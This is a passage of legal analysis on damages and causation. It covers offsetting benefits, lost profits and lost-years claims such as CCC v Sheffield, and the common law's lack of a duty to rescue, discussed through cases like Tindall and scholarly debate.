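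He added that there was no reason to assume the owners would have sold the ship in November 2009. This is less persuasive, because an owner who keeps a ship through a falling market is poorer whether or not they sell her. Fell and Field treat the award as exceeding the owners' actual loss, since the owners would not have made the sale without the breach, and they cite Andrew Burrows as criticising the decision for that reason. The point about rising prices is probably the better defence. Courts already exclude some losses caused by a breach on the ground that the defendant did not bear the risk of them, and here the Supreme Court excluded a gain on similar grounds.

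### The birth of a healthy child

A couple who pay for a sterilisation and then have a healthy child face years of expense that they had tried to avoid. They also have a child, whom they usually love. Courts have disagreed about whether to weigh the benefit of having the child against the expense.

In *McFarlane v Tayside Health Board* (1999), doctors had wrongly told a Scottish couple that the husband's vasectomy had worked, and the couple had a fifth child. The House of Lords allowed the mother to claim for the pregnancy and birth, but refused the cost of raising the child. The judges gave different reasons for the refusal. Lord Hope thought fairness required a deduction for the benefits of having the child, and that no court could calculate it. Lord Millett thought society had to regard a healthy child as a blessing that outweighed the cost, whatever the parents felt. Lord Steyn relied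 on what he believed ordinary people would think just.

Seven judges returned to the problem in *Rees v Darlington Memorial Hospital* (2003). Karina Rees had asked for a sterilisation because she was nearly blind and doubted she could look after a child. The operation failed through negligence, and she had a healthy son. The judges kept the *McFarlane* rule and, by four to three, refused her even the extra costs of raising him that were due to her disability. The majority instead awarded a fixed £15,000, on top of damages for the pregnancy and birth, because the hospital had taken away her chance to live as she had planned. The sum does not depend on what the child costs or on how happy the parents are.

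The High Court of Australia reached the opposite result in *Cattanach v Melchior* (2003), also by four to three, and upheld an award of about A$105,000 for raising a healthy boy. Justices McHugh and Gummow refused to reduce the award because of the joys of parenthood. They pointed out that an injured miner does not receive lower damages for lost earnings because he can now sit in the sun with a newspaper. In their view, a benefit reduces damages only for harm to the same interest, and the parents were claiming for financial loss. Queensland, New South Wales and South Australia then passed laws barring awards for the ordinary costs of raising a healthy child.

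The miner example is only a partial answer to Lord Millett's argument. The miner never wanted to stop work, and the Melchiors didn't want another child, yet a court could say that each had gained something of value. The Australian majority avoided having to put a price on the Melchiors' gain. But a parent who recovers the full cost of raising a child also keeps the benefits, which is the double payment that troubles critics of the collateral source rule.

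### A gain from one breach and a loss from the next

In the cases so far, one wrong produced both the loss and the disputed gain, but in the UK Supreme Court's *Stevens v Hotel Portfolio II UK Ltd* (2025), the gain came from one breach of duty and the loss from another. Andrew Ruhan, a director of Hotel Portfolio II (HPII), secretly bought three of the company's London hotels in 2005 through Anthony Stevens, who posed as the buyer's owner. HPII received the full market price of £125 million and would not have developed the hotels itself. Reselling the hotels earned Ruhan a profit of £102.26 million, most of which he spent on property projects in Qatar that failed.

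A director who makes a secret profit from his position holds it on a constructive trust, so the law treats it as the company's from the moment he receives it. Ruhan therefore broke one duty by making the profit and another by spending it. HPII could recover nothing from him. Stevens had dishonestly helped with both breaches, but a gain-based award required him to hand over only the £1.5 million he had made himself. HPII had to prove a loss to recover more from him.

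| What the court imagines away | HPII's position in the comparison world | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both breaches | It has the £125 million price and no share of any later profit | None |
| Only the spending | It has the £125 million and also owns the £102.26 million profit | £102.26 million |

Four of the five judges chose the second row. Lord Briggs reasoned that without the first breach there would have been no profit and no trust, so Ruhan would have had no duty to keep the money safe. In a contract case, a court imagines that the defendant performed the contract, not that the parties never made one. Similarly, if someone gives you a car and later takes it back without permission, you have lost a car. Briggs also thought that the first row would make HPII's ownership nearly worthless once the money was gone, because anyone who had helped to spend it would owe at most their own fee.

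Stevens also argued that even if spending the money was a loss, HPII had gained the same amount when Ruhan made the profit, and the court should set one against the other. A trustee normally cannot set a gain from one breach against a loss from a separate breach, so the beneficiary keeps the gain and the trustee bears the whole loss. A court made an exception in *Bartlett v Barclays Bank* (1980), where a bank acting as trustee had carelessly failed to stop a company it controlled from speculating in property. One project made money and another lost more, and the judge let the bank deduct the profit from the loss. Briggs put that result down to the bank's failure being a single continuing one, made in good faith. Ruhan's breaches had only dishonesty and greed in common, and Stevens could not show that refusing the set-off would be unjust.

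Lord Burrows, who had criticised *The New Flamenco*, dissented. He thought it artificial to split up a scheme whose whole purpose was to make the profit and put it out of HPII's reach. Without the scheme, he reasoned, HPII would have been in the same position. Lord Briggs answered that the loss had not been inevitable, because if Ruhan had bought a villa in France with the money, HPII could have claimed the villa.

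Burrows also objected that the result in effect made Stevens pay for Ruhan's profit, and that it could lead to double recovery. Suppose HPII would have developed the hotels itself and made £75 million. It could then claim £75 million for the lost opportunity and £102.26 million for the spent profit, a total of £177.26 million. No single comparison world contains both sums, because HPII and Ruhan could not each have developed the same hotels. A court could avoid the problem by making HPII choose between the two claims. The majority did not have to decide this, since HPII had lost no such opportunity and Stevens did not argue that HPII had already made a choice that barred its claim.

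## Proof of lost profits and earnings since 1858

In *Stevens*, the court knew the size of the lost profit because Ruhan had already made it. Most claimants say that the wrong stopped them from making money in the first place, so nobody can look up the figure. To award anything, a court has to estimate what a stadium that nobody built or a career that never began would have earned.

### The certainty rule and new businesses

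In *Griffin v. Colver* (1858), Judge Selden of the New York Court of Appeals considered a dispute over a steam engine that arrived late. According to the later case *Cassidy v. Le Fevre*, the seller sued for the price. The buyers wanted to deduct what they could have earned during the delay by running the engine with their other machinery.

The court refused. Selden explained that the law does not bar profits as such, but a claimant must prove damages with certainty, and the earnings of a business depend on too many chances. A carrier who fails to deliver goods does owe the difference between their price at the place of dispatch and their price at the destination. That difference is also a profit, but the owner can recover it because witnesses can prove market prices.

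Selden treated the requirement of certainty as separate from the rule in *Hadley*. A steamboat owner whose new boat is defective will naturally lose trips, but the profit on them may be impossible to prove. A clergyman who misses his tithes because a seller failed to deliver a horse may know exactly what he lost and still fail to recover it, because the seller could not have had the tithes in mind.

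The referee who tried the case had allowed the buyers a fair rent for the engine and machinery to compensate for the delay, and Selden approved. He thought that rents reflect the average profits of many businesses, risks included, and so usually come closer to the real loss than one owner's forecast. *John McC. Boyle vs. Charles Reeder* used a similar measure for a steam mill that had not yet started work. In effect, the court awards what people would pay for the chance to earn the profits, rather than what this owner would have earned. The award is therefore too small for an owner who would have done unusually well and too large for one who would have failed.

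Later American courts turned the certainty rule into a bar on lost profits for new businesses, which had no past accounts to project from. In *Evergreen Amusement v Milstead* (1955), Maryland's highest court applied the bar to a drive-in cinema that opened late because a contractor was slow to prepare the site. The owner could recover the rental value of the site but not the lost ticket sales.

Courts have since relaxed the rule against awarding lost profits to new businesses. In *Fera v Village Plaza* (1976), a landlord let a shop in a new mall to someone else after promising the claimants a ten-year lease. Their planned business had never opened, but the Michigan Supreme Court restored a jury's award of $200,000 for lost profits. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), expert evidence, market surveys and the records of similar businesses can make up for the lack of past accounts.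 Most American courts no longer reject a claim outright because the business is new, though its newness makes lost profits harder to prove.

*Kenford v County of Erie* (1986) shows how hard lost profits can still be to prove. In 1969 the county agreed to build a domed stadium near Buffalo, which a company called Dome Stadium was to run under a lease or, failing that, a 20-year management contract. The county then abandoned the project. A jury awarded Dome Stadium more than $25 million for 20 years of lost profits, but a lower appeal court struck out the award, and the New York Court of Appeals upheld that decision. The judges accepted that the company's experts had used sophisticated methods, but they did not think any method could make the forecasts reasonably certain. The forecasts depended on many assumptions, including how long the public would stay interested in particular sports. The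 judges also found no sign that the parties had expected the county to be liable for 20 years of profits, which is a separate objection under *Hadley*.

Zero is hard to defend as an estimate of the loss. A 20-year right to run a stadium is presumably worth something on the day the county breaks its promise, even if the stadium might lose money. Selden's reasoning about rent suggests asking what a buyer would have paid for that right. A federal appeals court did roughly this in *Schonfeld v Hilliard* (2000), where it rejected a claim for the forecast profits of an untried cable channel but let the claimant seek the market value of a lost contract to supply the programmes. But an expert may arrive at that market value by discounting the same uncertain profits.

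### Whether there was a loss, and how much

Courts usually want firmer proof that a claimant lost something than of how much they lost. The U.S. Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Story Parchment Co v Paterson Parchment Paper Co* (1931). Rival makers of parchment paper had conspired to cut prices and drive Story out of business. The jury put Story's loss at $65,000, but an appeal court set aside the award as speculative. The Supreme Court restored it, reasoning that the certainty rule excludes losses that may not have resulted from the wrong. If the wrong clearly caused some loss, the jury may make a reasonable estimate of the amount.

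*Bigelow v RKO Radio Pictures* (1946) concerned a Chicago cinema whose owners could not get new films early because distributors had conspired to favour other cinemas. The owners offered two ways to estimate what they would have earned without the conspiracy. One was the takings of a similar cinema that did get the films earlier, which suggested a loss of about $116,000. The other was their own takings before the conspiracy affected them, which suggested about $126,000. The jury awarded $120,000, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict, reasoning that a wrongdoer should bear the risk of uncertainty that the wrong had created.

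The court cited *Armory v Delamirie* (1722) for that principle. A chimney sweep's boy had found a jewel and taken it to a goldsmith's shop to learn its value. The apprentice removed the stones, and the shop gave the boy back an empty socket. Nobody could say how good the stones had been. The judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality that would fit, unless the goldsmith produced them.

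The goldsmith could have settled the question by producing the stones, but the film distributors could not have shown what the cinema would have taken if its films had arrived on time. Every wrong makes it impossible to know what would have happened without it. If *Armory* applied in full for that reason alone, every claimant could assume the most profitable business or career imaginable. Courts have generally not gone nearly that far. They accept rougher evidence of the amount but still look for a realistic estimate.

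### Turning a yearly loss into a lump sum

Someone whose injury stops them working loses income over many years, but normally receives damages for it all at once. English courts convert one into the other by multiplication:

award = yearly loss × multiplier

Lawyers call the yearly loss of take-home pay the multiplicand, and they multiply it by a figure called the multiplier. The multiplier is based on the number of working years lost, reduced because the claimant might have died before retirement anyway, and reduced further if they can invest the money at a return above inflation. For each lost year, the chance that the claimant would have been alive to earn the money is divided by (1 + discount rate) once for every year until then, and the multiplier is the sum of the results. Lawyers look it up in the Ogden Tables, a set of actuarial tables, and then adjust it for risks such as unemployment.

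Suppose an injury ends the career of a 48-year-old who would have earned £30,000 a year after tax until 68. Twenty years' pay comes to £600,000. With a discount rate of 0.5 per cent, which the Lord Chancellor set for England and Wales from January 2025, and, for simplicity, a 0.3 per cent chance of dying in each year, the multiplier applied to annual earnings is about 18.4. Deducting 15 per cent for possible spells out of work reduces it to 15.64, so the award is 15.64 × £30,000 = £469,200. At a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, the English rate until 2017, the multiplier before that deduction would be about 15.1 and the award about £385,000.

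Courts assess future financial loss in proportion to the chances rather than on the balance of probabilities, and leave out only what is fanciful or entirely speculative. Lord Burrows explained this approach in a 2026 judgment, which *The Supreme Court Allows Lost Years Claims for Children in CCC* (Gumbel and Arhestey, 2026) summarises. Under this approach, a 30 per cent chance of a promotion worth £100,000 can add £30,000 to the damages.

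### Earnings after an early death

That judgment was part of the UK Supreme Court's decision in *CCC v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2026). Negligence at a Sheffield hospital deprived CCC of oxygen during her birth in February 2015. She has severe cerebral palsy and a life expectancy of 29. The parties agreed that without the injury she would have had a normal lifespan, gained GCSEs and other qualifications, worked until 68 and then drawn a pension. They also agreed that her lost earnings up to age 29 came to £160,000.

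They disagreed about the years after 29, which lawyers call the lost years. CCC claimed half of £34,262 a year until retirement and then half of a £17,500 pension. In these claims, courts deduct what the claimant would have spent on her own living expenses, which presumably explains the halves. Before any adjustment by multiplier, 39 years at £17,131 comes to £668,109 for earnings alone. The UK Supreme Court's case page gives the whole lost-years claim as £823,506. The trial judge thought the true value would be "substantially lower", according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Supreme Court Holds That Damages for Lost Years Can Be Awarded to Young Children* (2026).

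The judge could award nothing for the lost years because of *Croke v Wiseman*, a Court of Appeal decision reported in 1982. The House of Lords had already allowed adults to claim for lost years in *Pickett v British Rail Engineering*, which it confirmed in *Gammell v Wilson*. But the Court of Appeal thought that such awards were meant to support the claimant's dependants, and that a badly injured young child would never have any. Later judges doubted this but had to follow it. Crown Office Chambers' *Supreme Court Removes Bar On Lost Years Damages For Young Children* (2026) mentions a 2007 case that got permission to appeal to the House of Lords and then settled.

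The Supreme Court overruled *Croke* by four to one. All five judges agreed that dependants were irrelevant, because the claim is for the claimant's own loss. The hospital trust also argued that nobody can know enough about a newborn baby to say what she would have earned, and that any award would therefore be speculation.

Lord Reed, who gave the majority judgment, answered that an adult's future is uncertain too. Where a claimant has clearly suffered a substantial loss, the court must value it as well as the evidence allows. He added that the hospital had caused the gap in the evidence by injuring the child so early, and that the gap should not deprive her of compensation. The reasoning resembles *Bigelow*. *Armory* might suggest assuming that she would have had the best career open to her, but the majority did not do so. Courts can start from average earnings and adjust them using evidence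 about the child's family.

The majority's strongest point was probably that courts routinely value a young child's lost earnings during her remaining life, as the two sides had done here in reaching the £160,000. The same evidence could be used to value her lost earnings from 29 to 68, with a rough percentage taken off for living expenses. The majority also saw no principled way to choose an age at which a child's prospects stop being too speculative.

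Lady Rose, dissenting, thought that the court would be valuing an average person's loss rather than CCC's. A judge has some evidence of an adult's abilities, but has to guess a baby's from sex, family background and social class. She also saw a risk of unfairness to defendants. Gumbel and Arhestey quote her example of a child whose father has spent most of his adult life in prison and whose brother lives on benefits. A court would be very unlikely to find that this child would also have earned nothing, and would probably use national averages, but children of successful parents could ask for more than the average. The Ogden Tables do not help with this, because they supply the multiplier, not the yearly loss.

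But if averages are not evidence of CCC's own loss after age 29, they are not evidence of her loss before 29 either. Lady Rose accepted the award for the years before 29 as an exception, because a living child needs money for her care, and pointed to the extra burden that lost-years awards would place on the NHS. The argument from need is less convincing in CCC's case, because the trial judge had separately awarded her £394,940 a year for care and case management, as well as a lump sum of £6,866,615.

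Neither side asked the court to reconsider *Pickett*, but Lord Burrows hoped a court would do so in a future case. He doubted that anyone can suffer a financial loss after their own death, and quoted the textbook *McGregor on Damages*: "Wages in heaven should not be awarded when they are not needed on earth." Lord Reed noted two explanations of what *Pickett* compensates. The first is that the loss is the pay CCC would have received at, say, 40, when she will probably be dead. The second is that her earning capacity is an asset that is worth less today than it would have been without the injury, so she suffers the loss while alive. The second explanation avoids Lord Burrows's objection, but he was uncomfortable with treating a person as a capital asset. The case has gone back to the trial judge to decide whether CCC has proved a loss for those years and, if so, how much.

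### A better agreement that nobody described

Mr Daily, the client in the High Court of Australia's *R Lawyers v Mr Daily & Anor* (2025), could not reach the stage at which a court estimates loss. Before his marriage in 2005, his solicitors drew up an agreement on how he and his future wife would divide their property if they separated. They had two children and separated in 2018. A court set the agreement aside because its terms were too uncertain and because enforcing it would cause hardship now that the couple had children. The judge provisionally gave Ms Daily half of the couple's net assets, which meant a payment to her of A$741,634.

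The solicitors had been negligent, and Mr Daily recovered A$38,000 for legal costs wasted on defending the agreement. He also claimed that the court's division left him worse off than he would have been with proper advice. He said that, properly advised, he would not have married, or the couple would have signed an agreement that provided for children and survived a challenge.

The trial judge did not accept that he would have called off the marriage. Chief Justice Gageler and two colleagues found that he had provided almost none of the evidence the court needed about the better agreement. He had not shown what a careful lawyer would have drafted in 2005, or that Ms Daily would have signed it. He did not have to produce the exact wording, but he had to show roughly what the agreement would have provided for children and what it would have cost him. Without that evidence, no court could judge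 whether the agreement would have survived a hardship challenge or left him better off. All five judges rejected the claim.

This is a stricter approach than in *CCC*, but the evidence was different. CCC's opponents had agreed that she would have worked until 68, and her yearly earnings could be estimated from statistics. Mr Daily had no similar agreement from his opponents. He could have asked an experienced family lawyer to describe a workable agreement. An appeal court had tried to save his claim by treating it as one for a lost chance to negotiate, but he rejected that description in the High Court.

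The same uncertainty helped him on another issue. The solicitors argued that he had suffered his loss in 2005, which would have put his negligence claim years out of time. The High Court disagreed, because nobody could have said in 2005 whether a binding agreement would leave him better or worse off than a court's division. Before the separation, either spouse's wealth or health might have changed enough to make the agreement worse for him.

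In July 2026 Mr Daily asked the High Court to clarify or vary its orders, and the court dismissed the application with costs in *R Lawyers v Mr Daily (No 2)* (2026).

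## Acts, omissions and the missing duty to rescue since 1898

Mr Daily's solicitors owed him a duty, so the court could ask what would have happened if they had done their job properly. Suppose instead that a man sits on a pier with a lifebelt beside him and watches a stranger drown. The stranger would have lived if the man had thrown the lifebelt, so the man's failure to act passes the but-for test. Under the common law, the stranger's family would still normally recover nothing, because the man had no duty to rescue him.

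If a man has no duty to throw a lifebelt to someone who is drowning, a claim against him for keeping it fails before the court considers causation. He committed no wrong, so the court cannot measure loss by asking what would have happened without one. Lawyers call doing harm misfeasance and failing to prevent it nonfeasance. A pure omission is a failure to help someone whose danger the defendant did not create.

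The rule has few supporters. Scordato defends it in *Understanding the Absence of a Duty to Reasonably Rescue in American Tort Law*, but he concedes that it does not match ordinary morality and that most of the world follows a different rule.

### A child in a mill and a man in a trench

*Buch v Amory Manufacturing Co*, usually dated 1898, concerned an eight-year-old boy who wandered into the machine room of a New Hampshire mill and caught his hand in the gearing. He apparently could not understand an order to leave. He sued the owners, arguing that they should have put him out by force. A jury found for the boy, but the state's highest court set the verdict aside.

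Chief Justice Carpenter reasoned in *Buch v Amory Manufacturing Co* that negligence means neglecting a legal duty, and that the duty to protect other people from harm is usually only a moral one. He imagined a man who sees a two-year-old on a railway track with a car approaching and could lift the child off in complete safety. If the man does nothing, he may be a "moral monster", but he owes no damages.

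The mill is a less clear example than the railway because the owners were running the machine that hurt the boy. Carpenter answered that they had not changed how they worked while the boy was there, so the moving gears were legally no different from an open pit. American courts now generally expect landowners to take some care for young children who trespass, and the boy might well win today, but in most states the man beside the railway would still have no duty to act.

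In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania applied the rule to an adult. Bigan ran a strip mine with deep trenches, one of which held several feet of water. Yania, who ran another mine, came to see him on business, jumped into the water and drowned. His widow alleged that Bigan had taunted him into jumping and then left him to die. The court held that words alone had not forced a competent adult to jump into water he could see. It also held that Bigan had no duty to rescue Yania unless he was legally responsible for putting him in danger.

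In *Bad Boys, Bad Men, and Bad Case Law*, Lake complains that the old rescue cases arose largely from the bad behaviour of a particular group of men, and that courts have since used those cases to turn away people who behaved responsibly.

### When a defendant does have to help

Judges have steadily widened the exceptions to the rule, as Heyman, in *Foundations of the Duty to Rescue*, describes. American and English courts sort them differently, but the main ones are these:

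1. Creating the danger. A person who puts someone in danger must take reasonable steps to get them out of it. Groninger, in *No Duty to Rescue*, includes defendants who caused an injury innocently as well as careless ones. A driver who hits a pedestrian through no fault of their own may therefore have to stop and help.
2. Taking on responsibility. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), a doctor telephoned for an ambulance at 4.25 pm for a woman with asthma. Call handlers twice said that it would arrive within minutes, but it came at 5.05 pm, and the delay left her with brain damage. The ambulance service was liable because it had in effect promised to come. Without its assurances she would have gone to hospital by car and arrived in time.
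3. Control over a third party. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), seven young offenders escaped from prison officers on an island and damaged a yacht. The Home Office owed the yacht's owner a duty because its officers had the boys in their charge.
4. Special relationships. Parents must protect their children, and schools their pupils. A father on the pier would have to throw the lifebelt to his own child. Landowners owe their neighbours a similar duty. When lightning set fire to a tree in *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967), the owner of the land had to take care to stop the fire spreading next door.
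5. Stopping others from helping. In *Soldano v O'Daniels* (1983), a man ran into a California bar to report that someone was threatening a customer across the road. The bartender would neither call the police nor let him use the telephone, and the customer was shot dead. The court held that the bar could be liable. England's first clear authority for this principle is the UK Supreme Court's *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024).

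The last exception is arguably just an application of the ordinary rule against doing harm, because a person who blocks a rescue makes the victim worse off. The judges in *Tindall* took this view.

### Public bodies from *Stovin* to *Poole*

English courts have worked out the rule mostly in claims against councils and emergency services. In *Stovin v Wise* (1996), a car pulled out of a junction and hit a motorcyclist. A bank of earth on railway land blocked the view. The council knew that the junction was dangerous and had decided to have the bank removed, but had not pursued this for most of a year. The House of Lords held by three to two that the council was not liable to the motorcyclist.

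Lord Hoffmann gave three reasons for treating omissions differently from acts. Telling people to act restricts their freedom more than telling them to be careful when they do act. A duty to rescue may fall on many people at once, and any one of them can ask "why pick on me?" His third reason was economic, that people should pay for the harm their activities do, because otherwise those activities look cheaper than they are, but there is no similar reason to make someone who is doing nothing spend money on a stranger.

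The economic argument is weak for easy rescues, since throwing a lifebelt takes almost no effort and saves a life. A council with a statutory power to make roads safe can hardly object that it has been singled out. For public bodies, Hoffmann relied more on the difference between funding a service with public money and also paying compensation whenever it fails.

The Supreme Court built on this in *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015). A woman rang 999 to report that her former partner had threatened to come back and kill her. Staff wrongly gave the call a lower priority. When she rang again about 15 minutes later, the call handler heard her scream. Officers found her stabbed to death. The judges held by five to two that the police had owed her no duty of care. The call handler had said only that she would pass the call on, and had not promised a quick response.

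The police lost *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018). Two officers trying to arrest a suspected drug dealer in a shopping street knocked down a frail woman of 76, and they and the suspect fell on top of her. Lord Reed reasoned that the police are liable for carelessly knocking someone over, just as a private person would be.

*N v Poole Borough Council* (2019) applied the same reasoning to social workers. The council had housed a mother and her two sons beside a family that harassed them for years. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the boys were arguing that social workers should have taken them into care. The court rejected the claim because the social workers had not created the danger and had not promised to protect the boys from it by investigating and monitoring their situation.

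### Worse than what?

In these cases, judges ask whether the defendant made matters worse or merely failed to make them better. To answer that, they need a baseline. In their judgment in *Tindall*, Lord Leggatt and Lord Burrows took one from the earlier cases. They compared the actual outcome with what would have happened if the defendant had never begun the activity in question.

| Case | What the public body did | If it had done nothing | Duty of care |
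|---|---|---|---|
| *East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1941) | Took 178 days to stop a flood that careful repairs would have stopped in 14 | The land floods for at least as long | No |
| *Capital & Counties v Hampshire* (1997), Hampshire fire | Turned off the sprinklers in a burning building | The sprinklers contain the fire | Yes |
| *Capital & Counties*, West Yorkshire fire | Could not find enough water to save a chapel | The chapel burns down | No |
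| *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004) | Painted "slow" on a road and let the paint disappear | The road has no marking | No |
| *Robinson* (2018) | Knocked over a pedestrian during an arrest | She is unhurt | Yes |

The usual way to measure the loss in *East Suffolk* would be to compare the flooding with what would have happened if the board had repaired the sea wall carefully. On that measure, the landowners suffered 164 extra days of flooding. But the judges asked about duty first, and compared the flooding with what would have happened if the board had never come. The landowners would have been no better off in that case. They could have recovered only if the board had flooded more of their land or made the flood last longer than it would have without any repairs.

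One reason for choosing the do-nothing baseline is consistency. A fire brigade has no common-law duty to answer a call. If it became liable for coming and fighting the fire badly, staying at the station would be legally safer. The baseline removes that incentive, but it also leaves the owner of a burning chapel with no claim, however careless the firefighters were.

American law is stricter once someone takes charge of a helpless person. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the rescuer must use reasonable care while that person is in their charge, even if they had no duty to start helping.

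The baseline also helps to classify apparent omissions. A driver parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake, and the car rolls into another. Forgetting is an omission, but the judges in *Tindall* looked at the whole activity of driving. If the driver had never driven there, the other car would be undamaged, so the driver has made matters worse.

The difficulty is deciding where an activity begins. A person who removes a warning sign makes a road more dangerous than it was a minute earlier. But if the same person put the sign there an hour earlier, the road may be no more dangerous than if they had never come.

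### The icy road

The Supreme Court faced that problem in *Tindall*. At about 4.30 am on 4 March 2014, Martin Kendall skidded on black ice on the A413 and rolled his car into a ditch. He tried to wave down a van and other traffic to warn the drivers, then rang the police. Officers arrived from 5.03 am, put a "police slow" sign on the northbound side, cleared the debris and asked for a gritter without conveying the urgency. Kendall left in an ambulance. The officers also left at 5.26 am, taking the sign with them. Between 5.45 and 5.52 am, a northbound driver skidded on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, killing both men.

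A disciplinary tribunal later found two officers guilty of misconduct and a third of gross misconduct. Valerie Tindall, the widow, sued the chief constable, who asked the courts to dismiss the claim without a trial. The judges therefore assumed that the facts she alleged were true.

| Compared with | State of the road after the police left | Worse? |
|---|---|---|
| The moment before they took the sign away | No sign, where there had been one | Yes |
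| The police staying and dealing with the ice | No warning, where there would have been one | Yes |
| The police never coming | No sign either way, but no Kendall waving at cars | Yes, because of Kendall |

The judges rejected the argument about the sign because removing it returned the road to its earlier state, as when the paint wore off in *Gorringe*. The northbound driver might have slowed down for the sign, but since the police had no duty to put one there, they had no duty to leave it in place.

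The argument based on Kendall's departure was stronger. The judges accepted that he would have gone on warning drivers if the police had not come. The argument did not require anyone to have told him to stop, since anyone in his place would expect the police to take over. It also did not matter that the officers had not been careless before he left. If their attendance as a whole created a foreseeable danger, they would have had to take reasonable steps to remove it.

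The claim passed the comparison with doing nothing but failed on foreseeability, because nothing suggested that the officers knew, or should have known, that Kendall was protecting anyone. The police saw him as an injured driver, and even if he had told the call handler about the van, he might have wanted help for himself.

This result depends heavily on Kendall's not having told the officers that he was stopping cars because of the ice. If he had, Valerie Tindall would probably have had a case to take to trial. Yet the officers knew about the ice either way, and it is hard to see why hearing this from him would have made them more to blame. The requirement makes better sense as part of the ordinary law of negligence, under which people have to guard only against dangers they can foresee creating.

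The same judgment disapproved *OLL v Secretary of State for Transport* (1997), in which the coastguard had allegedly sent a navy helicopter to the wrong place during a search for canoeists, four of whom died. The trial judge had thought it absurd to make the coastguard liable for misdirecting the navy when it would not be liable for misdirecting its own crews. The Supreme Court thought the two situations differed because the navy was an outside rescuer that might have reached the canoeists sooner if the coastguard had left it alone.

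*Tindall* has not made the police liable for failing to warn. In *Chief Constable of Northamptonshire Police v Woodcock* (2025), a neighbour told the police that a woman's violent former partner was outside her home. The police did not ring to warn her, and he attacked and seriously injured her. A High Court judge found that they had a duty to warn her, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision.

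### Duties to help in Vermont and Germany

Legislatures can create the duty that judges have refused to create. In *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?*, the American law professor David Hyman names Vermont, Rhode Island and Minnesota as states that had a general duty to rescue in 2006.

Vermont's Act dates from the 1960s. It requires anyone who knows that another person faces grave physical harm to give reasonable assistance, unless helping would endanger the rescuer or interfere with important duties to others, or someone else is already helping. Anyone who wilfully fails to comply can be fined up to $100. The Act also protects most unpaid rescuers from being sued for ordinary carelessness. Vermont's Supreme Court later held that the Act does not require bystanders to break up a fight.

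Germany's duty to rescue is in section 323c of its criminal code. A person who fails to help in an accident, a common danger or an emergency commits an offence if help was necessary and could reasonably be expected of them. Danger to the helper and conflicting duties count as reasons for not helping. The maximum sentence is a year in prison. Since 2017 the section has also covered people who obstruct someone else's help, a rule similar to the principle in *Tindall*.

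Under German law, a stranger who breaks section 323c is guilty of failing to help, whether or not help would have worked. A parent who lets a child drown can be guilty of homicide, because the law treats some people as guarantors of another's safety. The common law similarly imposes duties on people in special relationships, but German law adds a milder duty for everyone else.

A claim for damages requires a court to work out how much better off the victim would have been with help, whereas imposing a fine or prison sentence does not. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted in 2013 that section 323c can support such a claim.

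### Epstein, Weinrib and the problem of limits

In *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973), the American lawyer Richard Epstein argued that people should pay for the harm they cause, whether or not they were careless. He defined "cause" narrowly, to cover acts such as hitting someone, frightening them or leaving a dangerous object in their way. The man on the pier does nothing of the kind. Epstein thought the but-for test of causation was too broad, since it would make everyone within reach of a lifebelt a cause of the death.

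Epstein also argued that a duty to rescue would be hard to limit. Its supporters usually confine it to cases where helping is a small burden and prevents great harm. Epstein imagined a charity collector asking for $10 to save a starving child abroad. If a small burden and a large benefit justify a legal duty to throw the lifebelt, they seem to justify a legal duty to give the $10. The same reasoning would then require another $10 for the next child.

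In his answer, *The Case for a Duty to Rescue* (1980), Ernest Weinrib kept the distinction between creating a risk and failing to relieve one, but thought it did not rule out a duty of easy rescue in an emergency. In an emergency, the duty would fall on a particular person, the man on the pier, whereas millions of people could give to the starving child, and a government can share that burden through taxes. A drowning man cannot bargain for help in any normal way, so a duty to rescue him would not undermine the market as a duty to give away food might. Weinrib also argued that a law concerned with liberty should value people's physical safety, because they cannot use their liberty without it.

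Courts could apply the distinction between emergencies and poverty in most cases. It is less clear that the distinction answers Epstein's argument morally, because the child may starve while no government acts. It also does not limit how many emergencies one person may have to deal with. Someone living by a dangerous beach could face an easy rescue every weekend. A court could say that the total had become unreasonable, but it would then be making the kind of judgment about limits that Epstein wanted to avoid.

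Epstein's causal argument has its own difficulty with the exceptions. A father who watches his child drown uses no more force than a stranger who does the same. To hold the father liable, Epstein needs a duty based on something other than causing harm, such as having taken on the child's care. Once the law recognises such duties, the fact that a stranger did not cause the harm cannot by itself show that the stranger had no duty to rescue.

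Other objections to a duty to rescue are practical. Eugene Volokh argues in *Duties to Rescue and the Anticooperative Effects of Law* (1999) that punishing people who fail to help or report a crime could make them less cooperative later. A witness who panicked and did nothing might come forward the next day, but not if this meant confessing to an offence. The objection is strongest for crimes with few witnesses and weaker for accidents in which the police do not need the bystander's evidence.

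### Counting rescues

Hyman tried to find out how often bystanders refuse to help. According to the University of Illinois' *Ordinary heroes abound, expansive study of U.S. rescues shows*, he spent more than four years collecting reports of non-rescues from the media and other sources, and comparing them with records from the Carnegie Hero Fund, the American Red Cross and about 20 other organisations that give awards for rescues.

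| Average per year in the United States | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported non-rescues | 1.7 |
| Rescues that put the rescuer at risk | 263 |
| Rescues without such risk, such as first aid | 1,003 |

Hyman found that rescues outnumbered non-rescues by about 740 to one. About 100 people a year died trying to save someone else, six times the total who died from non-rescues in the previous ten years. Hyman concluded that Americans do not need a law to make them help.

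The counts are good evidence that many people help strangers, often at great risk, but the ratio is much less reliable. A rescue is recorded if somebody nominates the rescuer for an award, while a non-rescue is recorded only if someone notices that a bystander could have helped and a reporter or other source writes it down. The bystander has good reason to keep quiet. Many rescues also go unrecorded, but nobody knows whether the rate is the same. If the true number of non-rescues were 100 times the reported number and the rescue count were complete, there would be about seven rescues for every non-rescue.

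Hyman also compared states with and without a duty to rescue. The three states with a general duty contain a little over 2 per cent of the American population. At the national rate, they would together have about one reported non-rescue every 25 years, so the effect of a duty would be hard to detect even if it prevented every non-rescue.

If non-rescues are as rare as Hyman found, a duty to rescue would prevent few deaths but also burden few people, so their rarity does not settle whether the law should forbid them. The deaths of rescuers are a reason to teach people how to help safely. They are a weaker objection to a duty like Vermont's, which does not require anyone to put themselves in danger, though it might still encourage some people to do so.

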